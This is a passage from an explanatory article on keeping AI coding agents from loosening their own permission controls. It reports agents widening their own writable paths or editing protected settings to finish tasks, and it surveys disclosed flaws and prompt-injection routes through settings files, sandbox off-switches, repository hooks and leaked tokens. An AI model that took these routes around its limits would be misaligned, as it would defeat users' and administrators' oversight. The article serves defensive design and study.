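# Designing AI agent permissions so that the agent cannot switch off its own controls

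## What it means for an agent to control its own limits

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, called the harness, that runs the tools the model calls. The model receives a request, such as fixing a failing test, and replies with a tool call, which might open a file or run a command. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no more calls. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot often work on developers' own machines, with much of the developer's access to files and the network. Developers limit what an agent may do because models make errors and strangers can steer them through text the models read. A set of UT Austin slides on agent permissions reduces those limits to two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

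An agent's permission rules are often stored in a place the agent can write to. Suppose a developer lets a coding agent edit every file in a project but wants to approve each shell command. If the harness keeps the approval rule in a settings file inside the project, the agent can edit that file and then run commands without approval. The harness would still have applied its rules correctly, because the developer allowed the agent to edit every file in the project.

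Real products come close to this. When a Claude Code user approves a command and picks "don't ask again", the harness saves the new rule in a settings file at the root of the project's repository, and the rule also applies in later sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Vendors have put guards on such files. Claude Code normally asks before it writes to its project settings folder, and GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot's agent mode in the code editor VS Code would ask before changing certain files. But the guards are also settings. In VS Code, one setting controls which files need confirmation and another approves tools automatically in every project, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, including those for its own settings folder. Anyone judging such a design has to ask who can change the guard and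 who can change whatever protects it.

### Who can touch a control

Six parties affect the limits of a typical coding agent. The model can only request tool calls, but those calls can edit any file that the harness lets it write. The harness reads the rules, passes or blocks each call, and saves the user's standing approvals to disk. The user sets the task, answers prompts and edits settings by hand. The author of the repository, possibly a stranger, supplies the project's files, which can include shared settings, written instructions for the agent, and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set events, such as the start of a session). An administrator writes managed settings, which users and projects are not supposed to override. The vendor writes the harness, chooses its defaults and releases new versions.

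These parties are harder to separate on a real machine than in theory. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Unless something else prevents it, the agent's commands can therefore change any file that the user can change. A web page has no account on the machine, but if the model follows instructions on the page, the page's author can act with the agent's permissions. It therefore makes sense to treat the agent, and any content or program acting through it, as the single party that the control exists to limit.

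The control has three parts, which people often call "the permissions" as a group. The policy is the stored rules. The enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks an action according to those rules. In the example above, it is the code in the harness that holds back a command and shows a prompt. The control plane is everything used to write, deliver or change the policy, including the settings file, the dialog that saves rules to it, the administrator's account and the vendor's servers.

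A strong enforcement point does not make up for a weak control plane. A sandbox, for example, is a set of limits on files, network and processes that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one whose limits cover every script and subprocess that a command starts, which is far more than a prompt in the harness can cover. But *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code derives its sandbox limits from the same rules that its permission check reads. If someone deletes one of those rules, the operating system will enforce only the limits that remain.

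### Mistake, injection and choice

An agent can loosen its own limits by mistake while finishing a task. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) starts from such an incident in Dispach, an agent runtime that gives every agent a tool for editing its own configuration. A user asked for a new file, but the user's home directory was off limits to the agent. Although the user had not asked for wider permissions, the agent added that directory to its own list of writable places and then created the file.

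Hossain and Mahmud measured how often an agent changes its own protected settings. They wrote twelve requests that could lead to a change in one of six such settings, plus six harmless control requests. Half of the twelve named the change, and the rest only described a goal, such as reaching the agent's interface from a laptop on the same wifi. With no protection in place, a frontier model, gpt-5.6-luna, saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases. On the wifi request, it opened the interface to the local network in 5 of 6 passes, though the request did not mention that setting. The numbers are small, repeated passes of one request are correlated, and every request told the agent that it could change its settings, which surely raised the rate. The original incident did not recur in 24 passes. Still, the result fits the mechanism, in which the agent widens a limit because that is the shortest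 way to do what the user asked.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) explain in *KAIROS* that it works because user instructions and outside content enter the model in one stream, with no systematic marking of which is which. They describe the injected agent as a confused deputy, an older term for a program that has more authority than its caller and is led to use it on the caller's behalf. The attacker needs neither access to the machine nor a software flaw, because the agent stays within the authority it already has. If that authority covers the settings file, the attacker can use the agent to change it. For example, Dispach has a list of people who may message the agent. If the agent could extend that list, text in a message it was reading could lead it to add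 someone.

The remaining possibility is that the agent removes a limit on purpose. Training might leave a model disposed to pursue an outcome that the limit blocks, and removing the limit would then be a step toward that outcome. Hossain and Mahmud saw no sign of this. On the goal-only requests, every protected write did what the user literally asked. But people worried about insiders attacking controls long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes the threat of a legitimate user of a shared computer who could "modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls".

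The design goal is the same in each case, mainly because the enforcement point cannot detect motives. A request to write to a settings file looks the same whether the model was being helpful, deceived or hostile. If a control relied on judging intent, an attacker would try to fool that judgement. Hempel and colleagues therefore build their monitor so that confinement holds "whatever the cause" of the agent's misbehaviour, and they assume the agent may be fully adversarial.

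The causes differ in how hard they test a control. An agent that errs takes the nearest route around the control and often stops when refused, while a hostile or prompt-injected agent may try every route. A design that withstands deliberate evasion therefore also covers mistakes, but a good record against mistakes is only weak evidence that a design can withstand deliberate evasion.

### The reference monitor

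The standard defence against a hostile insider is still the reference monitor, which Anderson proposed. It is a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson thought the need for tamper-proofing was obvious, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The editable settings file breaks this requirement, which is easy to miss because nobody alters the code of the check. Anderson wrote of limiting programs to references authorised "by an external authority", but in the opening example the authority is no longer external, because the agent can write the list that constrains it.

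The "always invoked" requirement fails when there is a second way to reach the same object. In Claude Code, built-in file tools run inside the harness while shell commands start separate processes, and the University of Vermont warns its users that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* similarly cautions that the editor's approval step for sensitive files does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools. Under Anderson's rule, if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. NVIDIA notes that hooks often run outside the sandbox, so by this rule they must be as tamper-proof and as thoroughly examined as the sandbox, but few people who clone a repository examine its hooks that closely.

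The monitor must be small enough to verify, because nobody has grounds for calling a system secure without establishing that its monitor works in all cases. In Anderson's example, the hardware of a Honeywell machine kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the supervisor program ran with that check suspended. The supervisor couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Rules that match the text of shell commands have a comparable problem today. The harness has to account for wildcards, chained commands, wrappers and redirections, and Anthropic warns that such a deny rule isn't a security boundary around the program it names, because the agent can invoke the same program in another form.

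Hempel and colleagues try to satisfy Anderson's requirements by placing the monitor outside the agent, at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts produce the same kinds of file and network operations. Their guarantee assumes that there are no unmonitored channels and that the host is sound. These are strong assumptions, but they concern a boundary that someone can inspect.

### Three principles from 1975

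*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which apply directly to agents that might edit their own controls.

Least privilege means that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. A coding agent has to write source code, but it almost never has to write its own permission rules. Usually, it can change those rules only because they are in the same folder as the code. NVIDIA concludes that the agent should not be able to modify its configuration files at all, even with the user's approval inside the editor, and that the user should make such changes by hand.

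Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes errors easier to notice. A mistake in a system that lists what to allow tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a system that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal. Dispach's configuration tool follows the principle by refusing any setting that is not on its list, so a setting that developers add later stays unavailable until someone lists it. Similarly, when Claude Code can only partly analyse a shell command, it prompts the user, even though the command might only read files.

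Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different parties, instead of one. With two keys, Saltzer and Schroeder write, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. These three causes correspond almost exactly to mistake, injection and choice. For an agent, the principle implies that the party that asks for a looser rule should not also be able to put it into force.

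Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles served best as warnings rather than laws, and that a design violating one needs a careful second look.

### The target property

They also saw that a static list of permissions does not determine who can do what. They wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever access file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on.

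Their hardware example shows how the regress can end. A special register confines each program to its own stretch of memory. This would offer no protection if any program could load any value into the register, so the processor accepts a new value only when a certain bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the supervisor, so it cannot use the bit to change its own limits.

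The same demand on an agent's permissions can be put in one sentence: *no sequence of actions allowed under the current policy leads to a looser policy unless a party other than the agent authorises it.*

Fei and colleagues give a formal version for a neighbouring problem, in which an outside party answers the agent's permission prompts. They write M(R) for the set of actions that policy R refuses, counting every check that reads the policy, the sandbox included. If the run starts from the policy R₀, then every policy R that it can reach must satisfy

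M(R) ⊇ M(R₀),

which means that whatever the original policy refused, each later policy refuses too. Adapting this to the agent takes one adjustment. Fei and colleagues count only outright refusals, because their adversary is the one answering prompts. When the agent is the constrained party, actions that wait for a person's approval belong in the set as well. Otherwise deleting the approval rule in the opening example would not register as a loosening. And when another party does authorise a looser policy, that policy becomes the new R₀.

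Under the formula, a change that forbids ten more actions but permits one that was previously forbidden is still a loosening. The requirement covers whole sequences, so it can be violated even when each decision was correct under the rules in force at the time, as happened with the settings file. A sequence can also extend beyond one session. In the version of Dispach that Hossain and Mahmud measured, a changed setting took effect only at the next start, so a test that ended with the conversation would have missed the effect.

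A plugin that the agent installed, or a second agent that it started, still counts as the constrained party, so it cannot authorise a change to the agent's limits. Dispach does not loosen protected settings even when the owner asks in conversation, because it cannot tell the owner from a stranger whose message arrived through a channel. To widen a limit, the owner edits the file directly.

### Why telling the agent is not enough

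The simplest defence is a line in the agent's instructions forbidding it to change its own permissions. However obedient the model is, this does not meet the target property, which concerns what the policy allows. The enforcement point does not check the instructions, so it still allows the edit to the settings file. The prohibition only changes how likely the model is to request that edit. Microsoft writes that instructions "aren't an enforcement boundary", and Anthropic writes that they shape what Claude tries to do without changing what Claude Code allows.

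Hossain and Mahmud measured how well prohibitions work in practice. They tested one that named the protected settings, one that described the forbidden effects, and both together. They compared these with a check in the configuration tool that blocks writes to the protected settings. The table shows the cases in which the frontier model saved a protected value.

| Defence | Request describes a goal | Request names the change |
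|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check at the point of writing | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prohibition stopped the requests phrased in its own vocabulary and had no measurable effect on the others. Six wordings of each type are too few to make the exact rates reliable, but the pattern is bad for a security control because an attacker chooses the wording. The requests were also ordinary ones, with no adversary involved. An injected instruction competes with the prohibition inside the same stream of text, and a model trying to remove the limit can ignore the prohibition. A prohibition is still worth having to reduce mistakes. In the run that tested both prompts together, saved changes fell from 12 of 36 cases to 4.

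The two main models tried to save a protected value in 65 of 167 cases, and the tool-level check blocked every attempt. Hossain and Mahmud say this result follows from the code, but the attempts show that the models did run into the check. The check sits in only one tool, however, so an agent with a shell can bypass it by rewriting the configuration file directly. Dispach also treats enabling a shell as an ordinary capability change, which the agent may make for itself.

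## Recurring ways in which controls become editable

Since August 2025, vendors including Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed flaws that let a coding agent, or something acting through it, get past the agent's limits. Seven design mistakes account for the cases below, and vendors have made several of them independently. All seven concern the machine where the agent runs. Remotely changed flags, failed policy downloads and unchecked signatures can also loosen limits.

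Most of what follows comes from vendors' security advisories and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue. A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw. Many flaws also have a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. CVSS has several versions, so small differences between scores mean little.

### The agent can write to the stored policy

The settings-file problem from the opening example has occurred in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. *CVE-2025-53773*, by the security company Wiz, traces it to Copilot's ability to change project files without the user's approval, particularly the project's VS Code settings file. VS Code's settings include its approval rules, so the agent could loosen those rules.

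The official record makes this hard to see. CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) classifies the flaw as command injection and gives it a score of 7.8. The only affected product it lists is Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, so a team that used only VS Code and searched the record by product would have missed the flaw.

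In VS Code, the remedy was the confirmation step for sensitive files, which GitHub announced on 12 September 2025 as part of version 1.104. The policy stayed in the project, so the check has to cover every way of reaching it, which vendors have found difficult. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-62449* describes a later flaw that let an attacker bypass these protections through path traversal, in which a file path leads somewhere other than where the check assumes. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension.

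Claude Code had a similar gap in how it handled shell commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25723 Detail*, versions before 2.0.55 did not properly validate certain piped commands, so an attacker could bypass the limits on writing files and write to the .claude folder, which holds project settings. The attack worked only if the user had turned on the "accept edits" feature. People turn it on to avoid being asked about edits to ordinary source files, and probably few think of it as a decision about the permission rules.

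Moving the policy out of the project protects it better than guarding it there, and VS Code has partly done this. When a user in a local Copilot session chooses to always allow a command, VS Code now saves the rule in the user's personal settings. The local program that runs the agent picks up changes to those settings but does not copy settings from the project, so a rule that the agent adds to the project's file should not reach that program by this route. But the agent's commands run under the same user account that owns the personal settings, so the agent can still edit the policy there unless a sandbox or a separate account prevents it.

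### The protection covers only files that already exist

When a settings file is missing, the harness falls back on its defaults, so whoever creates the file changes the policy. Designers can easily overlook this if they think only about protecting existing files.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* describes this gap in Claude Code's Linux sandbox, which is built on a tool called bubblewrap. The sandbox left the project's settings folder writable. It made one file in that folder, settings.local.json, read-only, but it did not protect the main file, settings.json, if that file was missing at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could then create settings.json and put a hook in it. The next time the user started Claude Code, the harness would run the hook outside the sandbox, with the host machine's privileges.

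Throughout the first session, every process stayed inside the sandbox's limits. The only unusual event was the creation of a small file in a folder where the sandbox allowed writing. That file loosened the sandbox after an ordinary restart, so a tester who looked only for processes escaping during the first session would have found none.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, rated its severity 7.7, and NVD published the record in February 2026 without a score of its own. *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists all earlier versions as affected. Users with automatic updates received the fix, but the many organisations that hold every machine at one tested version had to install it themselves.

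Copilot had nearly the same flaw a few months earlier. VS Code's new guard asked for confirmation before the agent modified a sensitive file, but not before it created one. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) describes this flaw, CVE-2025-62222, which let an agent under prompt injection edit files such as the project's VS Code settings without the usual check. Copilot Chat 0.32.5 fixed it by guarding newly created files as well. The advisory also suggests keeping untrusted input out of the agent's loop as a workaround, but this is difficult for a coding agent because strangers wrote much of the code it reads.

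Guarding file creation protects only the files that someone has listed. If a later release reads settings from a new location, that location will be unprotected until a developer updates the list. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in systems that enumerate what to forbid. It is safer to forbid writing anywhere the harness looks for settings, including under file names that nobody has used yet. The rule should also cover the parent folder, since a program that can replace a folder can replace everything inside it. Read-only mounts are one way to enforce this.

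### The agent's tool call includes an off switch

Sandboxes regularly block legitimate work. A build may need a file outside the project, or a package manager may need a server that the network rules do not allow. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a command fails in Claude Code because of the sandbox, the model may retry it with an extra argument in the tool call to request that the harness run it outside the sandbox. The agent therefore requests the removal of its own limit through the same channel as all its other requests.

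The option is a deliberate feature, and it does not violate the target property as long as another party approves each use. Anthropic sends these retries through the normal permission process, so the user ordinarily sees a prompt. But if the user has saved an approval that matches the command, or is working in a mode that skips prompts, the command may run unconfined without anyone reviewing the request. Even a user who sees the prompt has an incentive to approve it, because the command has just failed, the sandbox appears to be the obstacle, and approving the retry is the quickest way to finish the task.

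Anthropic also provides a setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, that removes the option when set to false. The harness then ignores the extra argument, and commands have to run in the sandbox unless they are on a separate list of exclusions. This is clearly the better configuration for an agent that handles untrusted content, but the list should have the same protection as the setting, because an agent that could add a general-purpose program to it could again run commands outside the sandbox.

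In VS Code, the user controls the equivalent switch. In a Copilot session, it is in the menu where the user picks a permission level, and managed settings can require the sandbox and disable the switch. Approving a command does not expand what it can access from inside the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks something necessary, Microsoft recommends granting narrow extra access rather than running the command outside the sandbox.

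Keeping approval and confinement separate matters because products often relax one when the other is in place. For example, Copilot can run a sandboxed command without asking, even when the user has written a rule that would normally require a prompt for it. This is reasonable while the sandbox is on, but if an agent could turn the sandbox off without restoring the prompt, neither protection would remain.

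An option that appears to concern something else can also disable a control. Developers sometimes give an agent a Git worktree, a second working copy of a repository, so that its edits do not collide with their own. In VS Code's Agents window, worktree sessions always run at the "Allow all" permission level, which skips confirmation for every tool call. Microsoft itself points out that a worktree separates only the working files and does not limit access to the rest of the machine. Today a person chooses whether to use a worktree, but if a tool let an agent start new sessions and choose their options, the agent could avoid the confirmation prompts by requesting a worktree.

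### The harness computes the boundary from the model's values

When a model asks to run a command, it usually specifies a working directory, for example to run the tests in a subfolder. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes a bug in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, that could make the harness treat the model's chosen directory as the root of the sandbox's writable area, even if that directory was outside the folder where the user started the session.

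A flaw in Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 let the model's choice of directory move the sandbox boundary, so a working sandbox could enforce the boundary in the wrong place. The model could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6. It could occur without an attacker, because a model that chose an unsuitable directory by mistake would move the boundary just as much as one following an injected instruction.

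The working directory had become the equivalent of the register that confines the program in Saltzer and Schroeder's hardware example, and the model could set it with every call. The block on network access stayed in place. It is therefore worth some effort to set limits from separate inputs, so that one bad value cannot remove all of them.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw, and OpenAI's patch in version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on where the user started the session. The patch also converts the path to one standard form, so that links or relative references cannot disguise the real location. The Codex extension for code editors needed a separate update, to version 0.4.12, so anyone who had both and updated only the command-line program still had the flaw in the editor.

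The boundary now depends on the user's choice, as it should, but users choose carelessly. Someone who starts a session in their home directory has probably included years of unrelated files. The patch also covers only one value. Branch names, file paths and environment variables can all come from the model or a repository, so a designer has to check each one that helps set a limit. Path traversal in Copilot's file guard was a related failure, because the check relied on a path that the party it constrained could influence.

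### A repository's settings take effect before the user trusts it

Repositories often include tool settings so that everyone on a team gets the same behaviour. An agent's settings can include commands to run. If the harness applies these settings as soon as it starts, whoever wrote the repository can run programs on the machine of anyone who opens it.

NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail* reports that Codex CLI 0.23.0 and earlier loaded a project's environment and configuration files without asking the user. The configuration could define servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Starting such a server locally means running a command, so a command planted in the configuration would run as soon as someone started Codex inside the repository. The command-line agent of Cursor, an AI code editor, had a very similar flaw, CVE-2025-64109, which also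 involved the project's MCP settings. Exploiting either flaw did not require the model to do anything wrong, so a better-behaved model would not have helped.

The usual remedy is a trust prompt. The harness ignores the project's executable settings until the user confirms that they trust the folder or its author. VS Code offers a Restricted Mode for unfamiliar projects, and Microsoft tells users to check tasks, hooks and MCP server commands before leaving it.

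A single yes then covers a great deal, and users may not know what they are agreeing to. Claude Code used to ask, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to an advisory that GitLab republishes, the question did not properly explain that a yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning, which was a worthwhile change that better informed users, but their consent still covered just as much.

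The consent also lasts. In VS Code, once the user has trusted a project, MCP servers from its configuration can start without a separate prompt. Microsoft therefore advises reviewing the configuration files before trusting a repository, "including changes made by others". Later changes are harder to deal with, because if trust applies to the folder, it also covers any server that a colleague or an intruder adds after the user has granted it.

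People disagree about who is responsible for such failures. Jamf Threat Labs tracked attackers who sent victims malicious repositories, often as part of a supposed job application. Once a victim trusted the repository's author, VS Code automatically processed a task file in the project. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that Tyriar, a member of the VS Code team, placed responsibility mainly on the user's decision to trust. Tyriar also argued that scanning for particular files or folders would be incomplete, since a malicious repository could now consist of only a prompt injection in a markdown file.

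Tyriar is right about scanning, but that point also weakens the case for relying only on the trust decision. A careful user can inspect a task file or a list of hooks, but nobody can read every text file in a large repository to check whether one might steer a model. A better design prompts the user about each executable setting separately, shows the command it would run, and prompts again when the command changes. It also keeps the agent's limits in force after the user trusts the project, because a trusted project can still contain hostile text.

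### A management interface accepts a credential within the agent's reach

Some agents run continuously as a service that their owners manage through a web page or a network connection. The service recognises the owner by a credential, usually a long random string called a token. Anyone who presents the token can do whatever the owner can, which often includes changing the agent's permissions.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent with a central service called the gateway. In versions before 2026.1.29, the browser page for managing the gateway took the gateway's address from the link that opened the page, then automatically connected to that address and sent it the stored token (CVE-2026-25253). An attacker who got someone to open a misleading link could obtain the token and use it to gain the owner's control over the agent's sandbox and tool rules. The fix makes the page ask for confirmation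 before it connects to a new address.

The fix closed one way for the token to leak but did not reduce the token's powers. In this case an outsider obtained it through the browser, but the agent could obtain it more easily if it is stored in a configuration file that the agent's commands can read, because nobody would need to click a link. The agent could then connect to its own management interface as the owner, and every change it made there would look authorised. Like Dispach in conversation, a gateway that accepts a bare token cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger, but it grants the change to whoever holds the token.

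A sandbox does not automatically keep such credentials away from the agent. Microsoft warns that developer-tool directories and credentials can give sandboxed commands access beyond the project, and advises users to check which ones a sandboxed process can use, including those for Git and GitHub's command-line program. The risk is greater when a credential gives access to the agent's own host. VS Code's preview of GitHub environments lets other devices connect to sessions on a developer's machine, and a connected client gets a trusted owner's access to sessions, tools and project resources, not just to one conversation. Microsoft tells users to protect the account that registers the host.

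The agent's commands should run without any credential that can change policy. Where that is impractical, the service can issue separate credentials for using the agent and for administering it, so that a leak of the first does not expose the settings. Resetting the saved approvals after a leak does not revoke the leaked credential. If the old token is still valid, an attacker can use it to undo the restored permissions.

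### A trusted program acts on files the agent wrote

An agent can also cause actions outside its sandbox without leaving it or changing any permission rule. It writes a file that the sandbox lets it write, and a program outside the sandbox later reads the file and acts on it. CVE-2026-48124 in Cursor, fixed in version 3.0.0, is an example.

Git is an especially awkward example of such a program. Developers run it constantly, and editors run it in the background. It can start other programs, such as a helper that watches for changed files, although most people think of it as a tool for recording changes. If an agent can influence the data Git relies on, Git can become the agent's confused deputy.

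An advisory that GitLab republishes describes this problem in Claude Code. The harness allowed worktrees with the name that Git reserves for its data folder, and it allowed movement to worktrees outside the sandbox's context. The resulting confusion over which folder held Git's data let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home directory, such as a shell startup file, and then run code outside the macOS sandbox. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker needed the user to clone a malicious repository containing a prompt injection and run Claude Code on it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

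The case involves two trusted programs. Git acted on the contents of the repository, and the shell would later have acted on a file in the home directory. The developers of these programs had no reason to expect an adversary to be continually writing files as the user, with the user's knowledge. The Claude Code flaw with the missing settings file also fits this pattern, because the harness was a trusted program that ran a hook from inside its own sandbox.

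Fixing individual products doesn't solve the general problem, because a developer's machine is full of programs that act on project files. Build tools run build scripts, test runners load test files, and editors start extensions that read project configuration. Designers can't feasibly stop an agent from writing all of these files, since writing build scripts and tests is part of its job. They can instead run those programs inside the agent's sandbox, so that code the agent wrote never runs with more authority than the agent has. If a program must run outside the sandbox, its developers can turn off the features that execute code from the project, or a person can review the files first. Microsoft warns against relying on the editor's list of the agent's changes for that review, because the list can miss files altered by commands, scripts and outside tools.

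### The classes side by side

The table gives the assumption that failed in each class and a remedy that does more than patch the individual case.

| Class | Broken assumption | General remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can write to the policy | An agent with permission to edit the project will edit only the user's work | Store policy where nothing acting for the agent can write |
| Protection covers only existing files | A missing file has no effect | Protect the whole location, including names not yet in use |
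| The tool call includes an off switch | Somebody will examine each request to leave the sandbox | Remove the option, or require approval that no saved rule can supply |
| The boundary comes from the model's values | The model's inputs describe the task and cannot affect the limits | Set the boundary from the user's or administrator's input before the model acts |
| Repository settings apply before trust | The project's settings express the user's wishes | Hold back every setting that runs code or loosens policy until the user approves it |
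| The agent can reach a management credential | Only the owner holds the credential | Keep administrative credentials off the agent's side, and separate them from everyday ones |
| A trusted program acts on the agent's files | Only the agent's own processes need confining | Confine the programs that execute what the agent writes |

### What the cases cannot show about frequency

These records don't show how common each mistake is. The catalogues do not sort flaws by whether a constrained party could change its own limits, so a search by category would miss most of the cases in this section. The Copilot settings flaw is listed under command injection, the later bypass of its guard under path traversal, and the Codex boundary flaw under improper input validation. The entry for Claude Code's missing settings file comes closest, with the label "trust boundary violation", while the advisory on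 newly created files in VS Code gives no weakness category.

Whether a weakness is published also depends on the vendor. A documented feature such as Claude Code's retry outside the sandbox does not get a CVE, however risky it is in a particular setting. If a vendor considers trusting a repository the user's responsibility, it may not count what happens afterwards as a flaw in its product. Claude Code appears often here, which may be partly because Anthropic publishes advisories and credits outside researchers who report problems. A product with no advisories might be safer or might have had less scrutiny.

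Evidence on real attacks is equally limited. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists the Copilot flaw as not exploited and rates exploitation "less likely". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 13 August 2025, one day after disclosure. Both assessments date from the release of the fix and cannot rule out later or unnoticed attacks. Microsoft credits three researchers with different affiliations for the discovery, which suggests that the flaw was not especially hard to find.

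Severity scores describe how bad a successful attack would be and what it requires, but they do not estimate how often one happens. There is also no count of the sessions that ran on affected versions, so the number of advisories cannot be converted into a rate. Cases where controls are loosened by mistake are probably the most under-reported. When an agent widens its own permissions to finish a task and the task succeeds, the user has little reason to check the settings afterwards, let alone file a security report.

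## Listing every route by which a control can be changed

A control can become editable because of how several programs work together, even when none of them has a bug. Vendor advisories may miss such cases because each usually covers a flaw in one product. *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (Baldwin, 1987) describes a typical case from Unix. A user lets colleagues write to the user's home directory, perhaps to share a project. Write access to a directory includes the power to delete its files and create new ones. At login, Unix runs a start-up file from the home directory. A colleague can therefore replace that file with one whose commands will run with the user's privileges at the user's next login.

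Baldwin built a program that works out which privileges each user of a computer can gain, directly or indirectly, and ran it on MIT's machines. It almost always found a problem on its first run. Even on a system with sophisticated users and security-conscious staff, serious holes then appeared about twice a month. A designer can search an agent's permissions the same way, and for a single project a person can do much of the work by hand.

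### The procedure

The designer first lists the controls. A control is anything that, if changed, could let the agent do more, so the list includes the harness program as well as the approval rules and sandbox limits. The designer can then check the list against the seven classes of mistake to find controls that people forget, such as a tool-call option that turns off the sandbox.

Next to each control, the designer lists everything that determines its value. This can include files, environment variables (named values that a program passes to the programs it starts), command-line options, databases, server responses, and the program that reads them. It also includes the default that applies when no other value is set. Most controls have several sources, so the list should record which one takes precedence when they conflict.

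The designer then lists who has permission to write each source, whatever its value is today. When Govindavajhala and Appel built a scanner for Windows XP (*Automatic Configuration Vulnerability Analysis*, 2007), they found that the current properties of a background service were almost irrelevant to their analysis, but anyone with permission to change those properties could take over the machine. Writing here includes replacing the folder that holds a file, changing the file's access list, restoring an old copy and installing an update.

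The last step is to follow the indirect routes. For everything the agent can write to, the designer finds the programs that run it or act on its contents, and adds those programs' powers to the agent's. The added powers may open further routes, so the designer repeats this until a full pass adds nothing new.

This last step is easy to underestimate. Govindavajhala and Appel found routes from ordinary user to administrator in software from major vendors, including Adobe, IBM, Microsoft and Cisco. The routes came from badly chosen permissions, not from bugs in the code. Each vendor had configured its own program, but the machine's security depended on all the programs together.

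### The authority graph

The procedure amounts to a search through a directed graph. The nodes are parties, programs, files, credentials and controls. An arrow from *x* to *y* means that whoever controls *x* can write *y*, can cause *y* to run, or holds a credential for *y*. If S is the set of things within the agent's reach, the search is

S₀ = {agent}

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {y : some x in Sₖ has an arrow to y}

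Before the search, the designer deletes every arrow that works only with an independent authorisation, meaning a fresh decision by a party the agent does not control. The designer can also delete arrows that only allow a control to be tightened. The graph is finite, so the set that the search builds eventually stops growing. The design passes if the final set contains no control, meaning that *no path leads from the agent to a control without an independent authorisation*.

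Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, treat components as a single party, rather than as independent, if they share an administrator, an update mechanism or keys. Approvals from two services therefore count as one if the same account administers both. A second component also adds nothing if the first party can change its rule, supply all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it.

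Simple arrows cannot represent an action that needs two things at once. Merging code, for example, may require a branch from one account and an approval from another. If the designer draws a separate arrow for each, the graph exaggerates what either account can do. If the designer draws neither, the search misses the case where the agent obtains both. The designer can fix both problems by marking such a node as needing all its incoming arrows, and adding it to the set only when the agent has reached all their sources.

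Wu and colleagues look for the smallest groups of parties that could jointly cause an action, including through updates and recovery procedures. They applied the method to a protocol from their own company, Havenlon. The ordinary route needed five separate parties, but a route through certificate replacement needed only three, which illustrates why a recovery procedure belongs in the graph. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it analyzes a model of the protocol, not a deployed system.

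The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a second graph that records where content came from and where it can flow. This graph helps show who could steer the agent. The inventory doesn't need the graph, because it starts from the assumption that the agent may be following a stranger's instructions.

### What theory says about the search

A graph describes the permissions at one moment, but real systems let parties pass rights to each other and create new parties. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can predict the results of such changes. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each subject (an active party, such as a process) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell holds the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each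 command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another process the right to read the file.

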